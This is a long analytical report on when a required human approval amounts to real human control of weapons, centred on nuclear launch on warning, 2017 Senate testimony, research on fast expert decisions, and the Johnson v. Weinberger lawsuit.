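# Automatic and mechanised responses: when a required human decision amounts to human control

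## What "automatic" and "mechanised" mean

Armed forces require a person's approval before some of their weapons may fire, and sometimes that person has only minutes or seconds to give it. The best-known case is the warning of a nuclear missile attack. Satellites or radars report missiles in flight, and an officer on duty has a few minutes to work through a checklist. No missile leaves its silo until someone with the authority to order a launch approves it. Is a launch that follows such a warning automatic?

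People who agree about every fact of a procedure may still disagree about whether it is automatic. One may say it isn't because it requires a human decision, while another says it is because they doubt the person deciding has time to do much except go along. The word "automatic" covers both concerns, so it helps to give each its own term.

An *automatic response* follows its trigger without a fresh judgement of the case, whether people or machines carry it out. A *mechanised response* is one that machines carry out from trigger to effect, with no human act in between. *Fresh judgement* means a person's weighing of the present case, which could end in refusal if the facts called for it. An officer who approves a response has made a fresh judgement if other facts would have led him to refuse, but not if nothing on his screen could have done so, however carefully he read it. *Human authorisation*,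 an approval by a person without which the system may not act, therefore rules out a mechanised response, but the response may still be automatic.

Other writers use these terms differently. In *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an essay on what computers cannot reliably decide, "automatic Launch on Warning" means computer control of the missiles, which is the mechanised sense. Writers also disagree on what to call the same machine. The Soviet Union built Perimetr (the "Dead Hand" to Western writers) to launch its nuclear arsenal under certain conditions, such as the loss of the leaders who could have given the order. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls it "semiautomated", while an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, calls it "automated".

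The article in War on the Rocks also discusses Thomas Schelling's "little black box", a device that would launch by itself depending on what the adversary did, and the idea that a more automatic response gives the enemy less reason to test anyone's nerve. That argument depends on nobody being able to call the response off. A machine would meet this condition, and so, in principle, would a staff of people who never refuse.

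Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, came close to drawing the same distinction in 1984, when he sued the US Secretary of Defense over the capability to launch on warning. In his complaint, which Neumann (1985) reprinted in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, Johnson wrote of the capability's "essentially autonomous character" and of a response time too short for "the intercession of competent judgment". He defined the capability as a set of procedures, and procedures involve people. So he was willing to call a response autonomous because it lacked judgement, even though people still took part. He gave no separate name to the absence of any human act.

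### Four combinations

A response may involve a human act or not, and a fresh judgement or not, which makes four cells.

| | No fresh judgement | Fresh judgement |
|---|---|---|
| People carry it out | A launch crew turns its keys on any valid order | An officer weighs a warning and rejects it |
| Machines carry it out | A ship's close-in gun, in automatic mode, fires at an incoming missile | An operator studies a target, then releases a homing missile |

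The gun is the easy case because its response is both mechanised and automatic. Its radar detects the missile, its computer works out where to aim, and it fires, all in less time than a sailor would need to understand what was happening. Cases like this are probably why people use one word for both ideas in everyday speech.

Everyday speech copes less well with the launch crew. Officers in a control centre receive an order, check that it is genuine, and turn their keys. Suppose they would do this for any order that passed the check. The checking takes attention, but it bears only on the order, and nothing they could learn about the attack itself would stop them. Their response is automatic, though no machine gave it. (Real crews may or may not be like this. The example only needs a crew that is.)

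Stanislav Petrov did the opposite. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* describes how the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported an American missile launch just after midnight on 26 September 1983, with sirens and a red screen flashing the word "launch". Petrov's job was to report the launch to his superiors. He was uncertain, and he eventually treated the warning as a *false alarm*, a report of a threat where there is none. His response would have belonged in the same cell if he had weighed the same evidence and passed the warning on as real, because the cell covers anyone who weighs the case, whatever they decide.

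After release, a homing missile steers itself without further human input, so the response is mechanised from that point onwards. But a person weighed this particular target moments earlier. If one starts counting when the target comes into view, the response is not mechanised, because it includes the operator's decision to release the missile. Both terms describe a stretch of events, so anyone who uses them has to say where the stretch begins. Judgements also become outdated as time passes. A crew can send a loitering munition to patrol an area until it detects an enemy radar and dives on it. The crew has judged an area and a purpose, but no particular radar, so the attack is closer to the ship's gun than to the homing missile.

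The officer with the checklist belongs somewhere in the upper row, since nothing happens without a human act. The dispute is about which column.

### Launch on warning and launch under attack

His case is an instance of *launch on warning*, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. The missiles are themselves targets, so a country that waits may lose the means to retaliate. In *No Launch on Warning*, a paper for the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, Phillips describes a policy that requires someone to decide whether to launch, early enough for the missiles to be gone before the first detonation. In a longer working paper, he distinguishes between the capacity to launch that fast, the option of doing so, and the policy, under which commanders would actively consider a launch and probably carry it out. A country can keep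 the capacity and drop the policy, which is what he wants the United States and Russia to do.

Unlike Johnson's definition, this one includes a decision. Johnson defined a launch-on-warning capability as any set of procedures under which missiles might be launched in response to an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. A reader who starts from this definition will naturally call the launch a human decision, while one who starts from Johnson's will not, even if both know the same facts about the officers and missiles.

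The term *launch under attack* has a messier history. In the late 1970s the US Joint Chiefs of Staff added it to their dictionary of military terms, where it meant that the national authorities execute the nuclear war plan after "tactical warning" and "prior to first impact". (Tactical warning is information that an attack is already on its way, whereas strategic warning is intelligence that an enemy is preparing one.) Phillips points out that this is the same as launch on warning, and the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental publisher of declassified records, agrees that the Joint Chiefs defined the two terms identically.

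Military spokespeople sometimes said that their policy was launch under attack, not launch on warning, which implied that they would wait for a detonation. On another reading, launch on warning means acting on a single sensor system, radar or satellite, and launch under attack means acting once a second system confirms the first. Phillips thinks this second distinction is too uncertain to rely on, because commanders who had lost contact with one system would be under great pressure to act on the other alone.

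Strategic Air Command, which operated the Minuteman missiles, used the term "launch under attack" in its own way, according to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer whose work the National Security Archive cites. The usage came out of *pre-delegation*, in which a superior authorises a subordinate or a system in advance to use a weapon under stated conditions. The term described the delayed reaction of commanders with this authority, who had to wait for confirmation of an attack but not for evidence of massive destruction.

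This report treats the two terms as synonyms, as the Joint Chiefs' dictionary did. The rival senses still differ in substance, because a detonation or a second sensor's reading gives another fact that someone could weigh.

### From the sensor to the crew

A warning passes through many stages before it can lead to a launch, and machines carry out the first of them. In a print on the American false alerts of June 1980, the US Senate described first the sensors that detect a launch, then the computer centres and communication links that analyse the data. Borning (1987) thought the computers indispensable because strategies that allow little warning time need them both to analyse data and to control communications.

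Staff then assess the warning. If they cannot dismiss it, operators and commanders hold what Phillips calls a "threat conference", while the chief of Strategic Command contacts the president to advise him, and the president decides whether to retaliate. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, described much the same sequence in a 1961 letter to a senator, published by the National Security Archive: assess the warning, convene an emergency conference of the president and the other national authorities, and transmit an execution order to the commanders.

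The order then reaches the launch control centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* describes the upgraded Minuteman centres, where one component integrates communications from higher authority and passes instructions on, and another controls the weapon system. The crew acts last, using its keys. Among the people in this chain, the president has attracted the most worry because, according to von Hippel (2024) in *The Author Responds*, the American posture gives him less than ten minutes to decide.

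Fresh judgement could enter this chain at several points. An officer at a warning centre may reject the warning before any commander hears of it, or the president may decline to fire. By these definitions, a response can have automatic parts without being automatic as a whole. If the president has weighed the case, the launch is not automatic, even though the crew considered only whether the order was genuine. The more worrying possibility is that each person carries out his own step on the assumption that somebody else has weighed the case. The whole response is then automatic, even if a dozen people take part in it.

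An automatic response becomes mechanised as well when people are taken out of it. Two American deterrence experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have proposed something close to this, a system based on artificial intelligence and "predetermined response decisions" that, in their words, "detects, decides, and directs". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists summarised the proposal as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button.

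### Loops, and three words for machines

Writers on weapons usually describe the human role in such systems as *in the loop* or *on the loop*. A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop can stop a system that otherwise acts without approval. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, uses "in the loop" to distinguish semi-autonomous weapons, which would keep a person in that role, from autonomous weapons, which would not.

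The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" sort systems by what a person must do or may do, so they are much more useful for deciding whether a response is mechanised than whether it is automatic. An approval is a human act, and a response that needs one is not mechanised. With a person on the loop, the response is mechanised whenever he does not step in. We cannot tell from either arrangement whether he weighs anything. An operator in the loop may approve every target out of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A supervisor on the loop may study an engagement closely and let it run because he agrees with it, which is a fresh judgement that a record of button presses would not show. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, concludes that automated and autonomous features have in some situations left human control "effectively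 meaningless".

The words "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" are also easily confused. In common use, an automatic machine gives a fixed response to a simple input, as a mine does to pressure. An automated machine follows a longer set of rules and may combine many inputs. An autonomous machine pursues a goal and chooses among courses of action that its designers did not list one by one. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. CNAS instead treats autonomy as essentially a matter of handing a machine a task that a person used to do, a definition that quite simple devices can meet.

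Autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition, according to Scharre and Michael Horowitz, whom Cook quotes in *Taming Killer Robots*. Cook attributes much of the dispute over whether such weapons are lawful or wise to an unstated disagreement about what "autonomous" means. *Debating in Hi-Def* similarly complains that supporters and opponents are often debating different points.

All three adjectives rank machines, roughly by complexity, whereas the definitions at the start of this section classify responses, including those a person gives. Because fresh judgement is defined as a person's weighing, a weapon that selects and fires at targets nobody has looked at gives an automatic response, however sophisticated its software. Some readers will dislike this consequence, but the definition is limited to people because the argument about human control is over whether a person judged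 the case. If software also counted as judging, that question would need another name.

There are three main views of the officer with the checklist. The first is that the response is not automatic if nothing can fire until a person approves, however quickly the approval has to come. The second is that too little time makes the response automatic, because a person who can only run down a list and assent has not judged the case. The third is that people did decide, but earlier, when they wrote the procedure or implemented the capability. At the appeal hearing in the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1985), a judge restated Johnson's theory as the claim that implementing the capability is "in itself a decision to engage in nuclear combat".

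## The view that a required human decision is enough

People who hold the first view ask what would happen if the person who has to decide did nothing. A mine would still go off when someone stepped on it, but a missile that needs the president's approval would stay in its silo. They conclude that the response to a warning is not automatic, and that having little time makes no difference, because a person can say no as quickly as yes.

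Requiring a human decision shows only that the response is not mechanised. A careful defender of the view must also claim that a person who knows what he is approving, and could refuse, has judged the case by approving it. On this account, if he gave the case less thought than he could have, that was also his choice.

### What officials have said

Air Force officials stated this view plainly in 1989 when explaining REACT, an upgrade of the Minuteman launch centres. Two-person crews received war orders over three separate channels and checked them by hand against code books. Under the $507 million programme, a computer would sort the messages, handle duplicates, authenticate the orders and show the result on a screen. RISKS Digest (1989), an online forum about computer hazards, carried excerpts from a trade newspaper's report on the plan. In the report, Colonel Michael Mazzaro, a manager of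 the programme, denied any likeness to *WarGames*, a film about a computer that almost starts a nuclear war. "Man is in the loop the entire way," he said. "He makes the decisions."

It is hard to see which decisions he meant, since the computer was about to take over most of the checking. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, told the same newspaper that REACT would somewhat reduce human judgement in the launch centres. He expected little effect overall, because most of the judgement happens higher up, at NORAD (the command that assesses missile warnings for North America) or among the national leaders. This supports Mazzaro's conclusion but not his reason for it, because if the judgement happens higher up, a launch crew can be in the loop throughout without adding any.

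Clifford Johnson, whose 1984 lawsuit called the launch-on-warning capability autonomous, thought the launch crews added no judgement. In May 1989 he sued again and included the crews among the defendants. He alleged in RISKS Digest that they had standing orders to launch immediately on any cryptologically valid order. That was a litigant's claim, but a retired general's testimony in 2017 came close to confirming his point about judgement.

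James Miller, then a senior policy official at the Department of Defense, gave a more careful answer to written questions from Congress after a hearing in May 2011. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) presented it as a reply to the charge that American nuclear forces were on "hair trigger" alert. Miller wrote that parts of the force were "capable of rapid execution upon authorization from the President". He added that safeguards prevented accidental or unauthorised launches, and that the missiles' standing targets were in the open ocean in case one happened anyway.

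In Miller's sentence the speed comes after the authorisation, so he could concede that the forces were very fast without conceding anything about the president. But he did not say how long the president would have to decide. The safeguards he listed guard against an unauthorised launch but not against one that the president ordered in haste.

The fullest official statement of the view came in November 2017, at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing published as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). Senators worried about Donald Trump's threats against North Korea held the hearing, which their chairman said was the first on the subject by either chamber's foreign relations committee since 1976. General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told the senators, "This is a system controlled by human beings. Nothing happens automatically." Peter Feaver,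 a political scientist at Duke University, said that engineers could have built a system without any human element decades ago, but that every generation of strategic leaders had thought the idea foolhardy. Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense, said that nothing in the current guidance compelled the use of nuclear weapons, even in a high-end conflict.

Most of this would be true of any non-mechanised response. The senators learned more by asking what would happen if somebody said no.

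### The power to refuse

Defenders of this view hold that control consists in the power to refuse, whether or not anyone uses it. They see the president and his commanders as being like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. She may not touch the pedal during a whole lesson, but she is still in control of the car because she would brake if the pupil missed a red light.

The instructor controls the car because she has the pedal, is watching the road, and has learned when to press. If she fell asleep, she would still have the pedal but would no longer control the car. So the argument works only if the people who can refuse a launch are in a position to notice a reason for refusing, and would act on it.

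Kehler told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the military does not blindly follow orders, and that a nuclear order has to meet the same legal tests as any other: military necessity, proportionality, and distinction between military targets and civilians. Senator Ben Cardin asked whether Kehler could have disobeyed a president who ordered a nuclear first strike that failed those tests, and Kehler said yes. Senator Ron Johnson then asked about an order that had not gone through the proper process. Kehler replied that he would have raised a question about it and said, "I am not ready to proceed."

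When a senator asked what would happen if a commander resisted the president's order, Kehler said he did not know exactly. On the account McKeon gave later in the hearing, a commander could delay a determined president but not stop him. The president would probably have the secretary of defense order the commander to comply, and if the commander still resisted, the president would need a new secretary or a new commander. McKeon thought this would amount to a constitutional crisis.

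Delay may be enough to prevent a launch on warning, though, since the launch has to happen before the incoming missiles land. Kehler put the time available at roughly 30 to 40 minutes for a land-based missile from Eurasia and under 15 for one from a submarine. A commander who delayed that long would have prevented the launch, whatever happened to him afterwards.

But nobody at the hearing expected a commander to do this. Feaver distinguished between a president who wakes the military, perhaps in anger, and a military that wakes the president because missiles are coming. In the first case, the president would need many people to cooperate, and they would all ask questions. In the second, the president alone would decide within a very short time, and Feaver believed that the system would carry out his order. When Senator Jeff Merkley asked whether the commanders would still have to cooperate,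 Feaver said yes, but by cooperation he meant waking the president, advising him and presenting the options, and he didn't expect anyone to balk after that. Kehler did say he could imagine calling a halt even with little time. Still, most of what the witnesses said about questioning an order concerned a president who starts a war, so it gives much less support to the first view in the case of a warning.

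Another gap is that the duty Kehler described applies only to illegal orders. Suppose the president believes a false warning and picks an option that military lawyers have already reviewed, and the order reaches the commander through the proper channels. The order could pass every legal test the commander knows and still be a catastrophic mistake. To refuse it, the commander would have to doubt the warning, which is a different skill from knowing the law of war.

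Launch crews have hardly any power to refuse. Kehler, who spent much of his early career in a launch control centre, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he had no way of knowing there whether a target was lawful and relied on the people above him. McKeon said the system is meant to protect a 23-year-old lieutenant from having to make such a grave decision, which belongs to the four-star generals and the secretary. This arrangement is humane and perhaps sensible, but the lieutenant is the man in the loop whom Mazzaro was talking about in 1989.

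Senator Todd Young asked about training. He knew of none in what he called "discernment", by which he meant practice at applying the legal principles to particular contingencies, for instance in war games. Kehler replied that everyone in uniform, including the nuclear forces, trains in the law of armed conflict. He did not describe an exercise in which the right answer was to refuse. (There may be some. Young himself expected the details to be highly classified.)

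Armed forces also have reasons to discourage refusal. Feaver described an "always/never" dilemma. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise, and measures that help with one tend to hurt the other. If officers readily questioned launch orders, the weapons would be less certain to work when the president ordered their use. Senator Marco Rubio worried about "bunker lawyers" at every level of the chain of command who might disobey any order they disagreed with. Senator Edward Markey worried instead that officials who owed their jobs to the president would not resist him if he insisted.

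Senator Cory Booker asked Kehler in writing for cases from the past 50 years in which American officers had refused an unlawful order. Kehler was not aware of any in which officers had intentionally been given one, but he knew of many in which people raised legal concerns and resolved them before an order went out. Defenders of the view can fairly say that officers refuse early, by objecting in meetings, where no one would record the objection as a refusal. Critics can fairly reply that nobody knows what a refusal would look like after an order went out, including Kehler, whose job it would have been to refuse.

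The first view is strongest when applied to the president. He has no superior to overrule him, and no guidance obliges him to fire. If he declines, there is no launch. He has a real power to refuse, in law and in practice, provided he can find a reason to use it in the minutes he has.

### Who answers for the decision

Defenders also point out that a required approval ties the decision to a particular person. When a machine acts alone, its designers, its owners and the officers who deployed it can each blame the others, which is harder to do when one person had to approve the action.

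In the American system, the president is the person responsible for the decision to use nuclear weapons. Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the 2017 hearing, explained that no general, admiral or defense secretary may order their use, because the country wants that choice under political control. Feaver told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that voters had chosen the president on Election Day to make this decision. Kehler took some of the responsibility himself, saying it had been his job to resolve legal doubts on behalf of the crews.

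Yet people answer for many things they never made a judgement about. A ship's captain, for example, answers for a collision that happened while he was asleep. So knowing who must answer for a launch does not establish whether that person weighed the decision.

A better version of the argument is that someone who expects to account for a decision has a reason to examine it more carefully beforehand. This is plausible for an officer who approves targets in a conventional war and can expect questions about a bad strike. It is less plausible for a president facing a nuclear attack, who may not expect to survive and may doubt that anyone will be left to hold an inquiry. If he does think about how history will judge him, he could as easily fear blame for failing to respond.

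### Fast decisions by experienced people

Critics of the first view will object that the powers and duties of the person who decides don't matter if he has no time to think. Defenders of the view can use research on firefighters to give a good answer.

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each recounted a difficult or unusual incident without interruption. The interviewers then went back over it along a timeline, asking what he had seen at each stage and what else he could have done. The interviews covered 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, and yielded 156 decision points, which the researchers defined as moments when another course of action was open.

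The officers took less than a minute over 78% of these decisions, often less than 30 seconds. They compared options in fewer than 12%. In 127 of the 156 cases they recognised a familiar type of situation and did what it called for. The interviewers probably did not suggest this answer to the officers, because they probed first for deliberate comparison and asked about other ways of deciding only when they could not find it. They named the pattern *recognition-primed decision*. In the later, fuller account, a commander thinks of one plausible action, imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work, and then does it, adjusts it or moves on to the next.

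The officers did not feel that they were deciding anything. When asked how long a choice had taken, some answered that they had just done it "automatically". The defender cites these officers as experts, but their answers seem to support the other side.

One of these fire officers led his crew into a burning house, found what seemed to be the source of the fire at the back, and turned a hose on it. The water had less effect than it should have. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought that the pattern was wrong, because heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together, and here they did not.

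He had gone in with a routine response and abandoned it when it no longer fitted the facts. If the water had worked, he would presumably have stayed. Leaving was a fresh judgement, even though he compared no options and could not have explained his decision. So a minute is not always too short for a fresh judgement, and feeling that one is acting automatically is a poor guide to whether one is.

The study's evidence is limited. It relies on officers' memories, some of them more than five years old, and the researchers did not formally check whether two people would code the same interview alike. They also did not study whether the decisions were correct. When an officer could not name an alternative, the interviewers sometimes suggested one, even one that only a novice would be foolish enough to consider. Some of the 156 "decisions" may therefore have been closer to habit, with the officer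 considering no alternative. The researchers found only three cases, including the burning house, in which the plan changed because the situation did not match the familiar pattern.

One incident, a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week, went quite differently. The local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it. They made many of their choices in groups, sometimes over several hours, and eventually called in consultants. Experienced people decided quickly in situations they recognised but slowed down in unfamiliar ones. A president who has just heard of a missile attack is also in an unfamiliar situation, but cannot slow down.

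### Practice with feedback

Gary Klein, who led the firefighter study, later compared views with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, their 2009 paper, sets out two conditions for trusting a quick judgement. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that really do go with what the person is trying to detect, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them through practice with good feedback. Fires meet the first condition, since a building about to collapse usually shows some sign of it, and a long career meets the second. Long-range political forecasting fails the first. A fire commander can fail the second when a skyscraper fire causes a kind of damage he has never seen.

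The person's confidence does not help to tell these cases apart. Someone without the relevant skill may also have an immediate, compelling intuition, often because he has answered an easier question without noticing.

Nuclear attack falls well short of the second condition, because no president or warning officer has ever seen a large one and learned from experience which early signs accompany a real attack. The president also wouldn't get the kind of feedback that saved the crew in the burning house. A fire commander can turn on the water, see what it does and change his mind, but Corker said there is no way to revoke a launch order once the president has given it and the military has verified it.

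Kahneman and Klein were asking when intuitions are accurate, and a defender could fairly object that a wrong judgement is still a judgement. But if a president's intuition came from the alarm in the room, or from how confident the briefing officer sounded, it might have been the same whether or not the missiles were real, and that would not be a fresh judgement.

The defender's better reply is that exercises can substitute for experience. Kahneman and Klein themselves credited fire commanders with "both real and virtual experience", and noted that the commanders had probably imagined many more fires than they had fought. Kehler wrote that the nuclear forces frequently hold tests and exercises to validate both the systems and the people. Drills let a crew practise for a rare emergency dozens of times and learn afterwards what it got wrong.

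What people learn from a drill depends on who wrote it and what the examiners reward. A simulated attack uses the cues its designers expect in a real one, and no one has been able to check those cues. If the examiners mark speed and correct procedure, people will get better at both. They would learn to refuse only from exercises in which refusing was sometimes right. Surprise is also hard to arrange. In RISKS Digest in 1989, Dennis Mumaugh drew on his own time in a military organisation to complain that units rarely faced surprise tests, and that any commander who got word of an inspection prepared his men and equipment for it. This is one man's anecdote, but the problem he describes is general.

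The staff who assess warnings also get practice outside drills. According to Kehler, the satellites and radars detect missile launches and other events around the world every day. Nearly all of these are harmless, and the staff can find out what each one was. So they should become good at recognising ordinary launches and noticing when something does not fit, much as the officer did in the burning house. A president does not get this daily practice and has to rely on what the staff tell him.

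## The view that too little time makes a response automatic

People who hold this view agree that nothing fires until someone approves. But they doubt that the approval changes anything when the president has only a few minutes to give it, so they conclude that the launch is automatic even though a person took part.

Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, came close to this view in 1969. He feared that launch on warning would leave the choice to a "preprogrammed President", and he thought it morally and politically unacceptable for anyone to make so terrible a decision at such short notice. Schaefer (1981), in *‘Launch On Warning’*, cited York and went further. Most schemes then under discussion let the president veto a launch, but she called the veto "nearly useless" because he would not have time to make a well-informed decision, technically or politically.

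Schaefer also wrote that launch on warning would leave the decision "entirely to machines", but said in the next sentence that most versions let the president say yes or no. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher whom Schaefer interviewed, distinguished between these two systems. She was sure that nobody would deploy a fully automated one, but she expected the armed forces to develop smoothly interlocking procedures for evaluating a warning and responding to it, under which missiles could be launched while the country was under attack.

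Clifford Johnson, a Londoner who managed computers at Stanford University, took the argument to court. He decided to act when cruise missiles arrived in his home town. On 29 February 1984, with the advice and endorsement of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, he filed a complaint against Caspar Weinberger, the US Secretary of Defense. He acted as his own lawyer.

### The complaint

The main count, which Neumann reprinted, has seven short paragraphs. (A second count relied on the United Nations Charter, which requires countries to settle their disputes without endangering peace, security or justice.) Johnson asked for a declaration that launch-on-warning capability is unconstitutional in peacetime.

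Johnson began by defining the capability as any procedures under which missiles "may" be launched on an unconfirmed warning. Because of the word "may", he had to show only that the procedures allowed such a launch, not that anyone intended one. The definition was otherwise narrow. It applied only to "non-recoverable" missiles, which excluded bombers because they can turn back, and only to retaliation, which excluded interceptors that shoot down incoming warheads.

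Next he alleged that the government openly threatened to use the capability and certainly could use it. He then claimed that the response time was now "so short as to preclude the intercession of competent judgment" by the president or his agents. He gave no number of minutes and did not explain what would make a judgement competent. Including the agents also commits him to saying that the officers who assess the warning have no time to judge it either, which is much more than he needed for an argument about the president.

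In the following paragraph Johnson referred to the capability's "essentially autonomous character". He offered no separate argument for this, so he must have thought it followed from the lack of time. Since procedures involve people, he probably meant that the people in them could not affect the result, which makes the response automatic but not mechanised. He inferred from this a substantial probability of accidental nuclear war through computer error. He left out a step, which is that a computer's mistake will cause a launch if nobody has time to catch it.

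Johnson then turned to the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. He claimed that the probability of accidental war "substantially surrenders" both Congress's power and the president's ability to command.

The argument about Congress concerns who decides, and has little to do with whether the response is automatic. Congress could not meet and vote in the half-hour before a missile lands, but a president who thought for a week and then launched without asking Congress would bypass it just as completely. The argument about command depends on the president having no time to judge, because a president hardly commands a launch that he had no chance to think about.

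Johnson made both conclusions rest on the probability of an accident, which is odd because a risk of error doesn't by itself take a power away from anyone. If the sensors and computers never made a mistake, there would be no accidental war, but the president would still not be commanding the missiles if they left before he could consider the warning. The argument about command doesn't depend on computer errors, but Johnson made it look like a complaint about unreliable equipment.

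### The hearing

The district court dismissed the suit on 18 July 1984, and Johnson appealed. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, Ferguson, Norris and Wiggins, heard the appeal in San Francisco on 10 July 1985. By then Johnson had a lawyer, Claudia Brisson.

Brisson gave a better version of the argument about command. According to the transcript of the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), she said that launch on warning was unconstitutional because it delegated the president's power to a computer, "removing his ability to exercise discretion". This argument doesn't depend on whether the computer is right. The Constitution gives the power to command to one office, so the president may have other people carry out his orders, but not make the choice for him. Brisson argued that launch on warning takes that choice from him because the warning system fixes the outcome before he can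 choose.

A judge asked whether Congress could solve the problem by approving the capability. Brisson answered that approval would resolve the objection about Congress's power but not the one about the commander in chief. That seems correct, because a vote in Congress might make the procedure more legitimate but wouldn't give the president more time to decide.

She also conceded too much when she said that Johnson would have no objection if the country were already at war. The concession fits the argument about Congress, which would have had its chance to declare war. But if a lack of time takes away a president's command in peacetime, it does so in wartime too, because he has no more time to judge a warning then.

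Then, while questioning the government's lawyer, a judge restated Johnson's theory. With this kind of capability, he said, the country could commit an act of war "without any decision being made by anyone". The decision would pass to a computer, and "no human being will be involved in that decision". (He went on to say that adopting the capability would then itself be the decision to fight, which is the third view.)

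John Penrose, the Assistant United States Attorney who represented Weinberger, replied that he was not sure that was the theory. He had good reason to doubt it, because Johnson had written only that nobody could judge competently in the time available. That could still be true if people received the warning, conferred and approved a launch, which this report would call an automatic response. The judge took Johnson to be alleging a mechanised response, in which no people take part.

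Johnson and Brisson's own wording had encouraged the mistake. Johnson had called the capability autonomous, Brisson had just told the court about delegation to a computer, and Johnson later circulated the transcript under the title "Can a computer declare war?" The Los Angeles Times made the same mistake in *The State* (1985), reporting that Johnson wanted to stop the United States from firing "as soon as computers decide" that it was under attack.

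To defeat the judge's version, the government would only have had to point to one required human approval, such as the president's. Against Johnson's own version, it would have had to show that at least one of the people approving could tell a real attack from a false alarm in the time available, however many approvals were required. That is much harder to show, and much closer to what worries people about launch on warning.

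Later in the hearing, a judge came closer to the complaint. He said missiles could arrive within minutes, and because of that "there isn't an opportunity for human judgment to react to the events". He was now describing a lack of time rather than an absence of people, although he left out the word "competent". But near the end, a judge returned to the complaint about unreliable equipment, saying the plaintiff was concerned that machines are fallible, which was true of every machine we use, including automobiles. A driver whose car is unreliable can usually brake or steer, and Johnson's point was that nobody would have time to do the equivalent.

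### The government's answer

Penrose told the Ninth Circuit that the issue was whether a court should consider launch on warning at all, not whether the capability was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision" (the Supreme Court's 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens). He did not defend the capability itself.

Penrose relied on the political question doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine* explains that federal courts decline to settle certain controversies because the political branches are the more appropriate ones to resolve them. There is no precise test, but lawyers start from *Baker v. Carr*, a Supreme Court case that lists several signs of a political question. Penrose used two of them. One is that the text of the Constitution commits the issue to another branch. He said launch on warning was plainly a military and diplomatic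 matter, and that such matters belong to Congress and the president.

The judges challenged this. One of them said that only Congress can declare war, so the case was a constitutional issue rather than a political question. Penrose answered that a president may commit forces to conflicts that are limited in time and scope. Penrose thought that launching nuclear missiles would be limited in time, and the judge replied, "It would be very limited in time for everyone."

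Under further questioning, Penrose conceded that the courts can decide whether a president is taking the country to war without Congress, given the right facts, but he denied that Johnson's case presented those facts. In his reading, Johnson accepted that the president may launch missiles without a declaration of war in some circumstances, and objected only to launching before anyone had confirmed the impact of an incoming missile, or to the president delegating the launch to computers or sensors.

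A judge then helped him with an example. If a large number of foreign bombers had flown over American soil in about 1940, would the president have had to wait for the bombs to fall, and for Congress to meet, before sending up interceptors? Penrose said no, and agreed that the president could also have struck the airfield the bombers came from. This is a good answer to Johnson's argument about Congress, since it suggests that a president may respond to an attack before Congress declares war. It doesn't answer the argument about command, because in the judge's example someone had already identified the aircraft as bombers, and the president would then have chosen what to do about them.

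Penrose said that a missile from a submarine off Washington might land in three minutes "this year, maybe 90 seconds next year". He argued that the Constitution could not forbid the government to build something that would make an enemy think the United States could still respond. This is a reasonable argument for deterrence, and a judge agreed that such technology would be a powerful deterrent. But with this example Penrose came close to conceding Johnson's claim about time. If a president had 90 seconds from launch to impact, and the sensors and staff used some of them, it is hard to imagine what competent judgement he could contribute.

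Penrose also relied on the other sign of a political question, the lack of a standard that a court could discover and apply, but his time ran out as he reached it. It raises the most awkward question for the second view, which is how much time is enough. If three minutes is too little for a president to judge a warning, a court would have to say whether six would do, or ten, and it is not obvious what it could base the number on.

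### What the courts decided

The district court had accepted the political question argument. According to the Los Angeles Times, the trial judge said the suit raised "political issues" that courts are not competent to decide. In November 1985 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It found no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy, and federal courts may not give advisory opinions, which are opinions on questions that no actual dispute requires them to settle.

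The hearing had pointed towards this result. When Brisson told the Ninth Circuit that launch on warning was openly threatened and certainly possible, a judge replied that he supposed anything was possible, but that he needed something more concrete. She first said that the capability already existed, then agreed that it was not implemented, then said again that it existed and that Johnson might need to amend the complaint. Johnson wanted a declaration based on public knowledge and did not want to call military witnesses to testify about their orders. Brisson suggested that members of the armed forces might come forward after a declaration to support a request for an injunction, but the judges evidently wanted the evidence first.

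Johnson's complaint challenged a capability, but the court asked for evidence of a policy. A country can have procedures for launching on warning without having decided to use them, and Johnson had written his definition to cover that case. Evidence of the capability was easier to find. According to the National Security Archive, one of war planners' enduring priorities was having the means to strike Soviet missile sites and command centres as soon as a warning came in. Evidence of an adopted policy would presumably have been in the war plans, which Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford, would not have been able to see.

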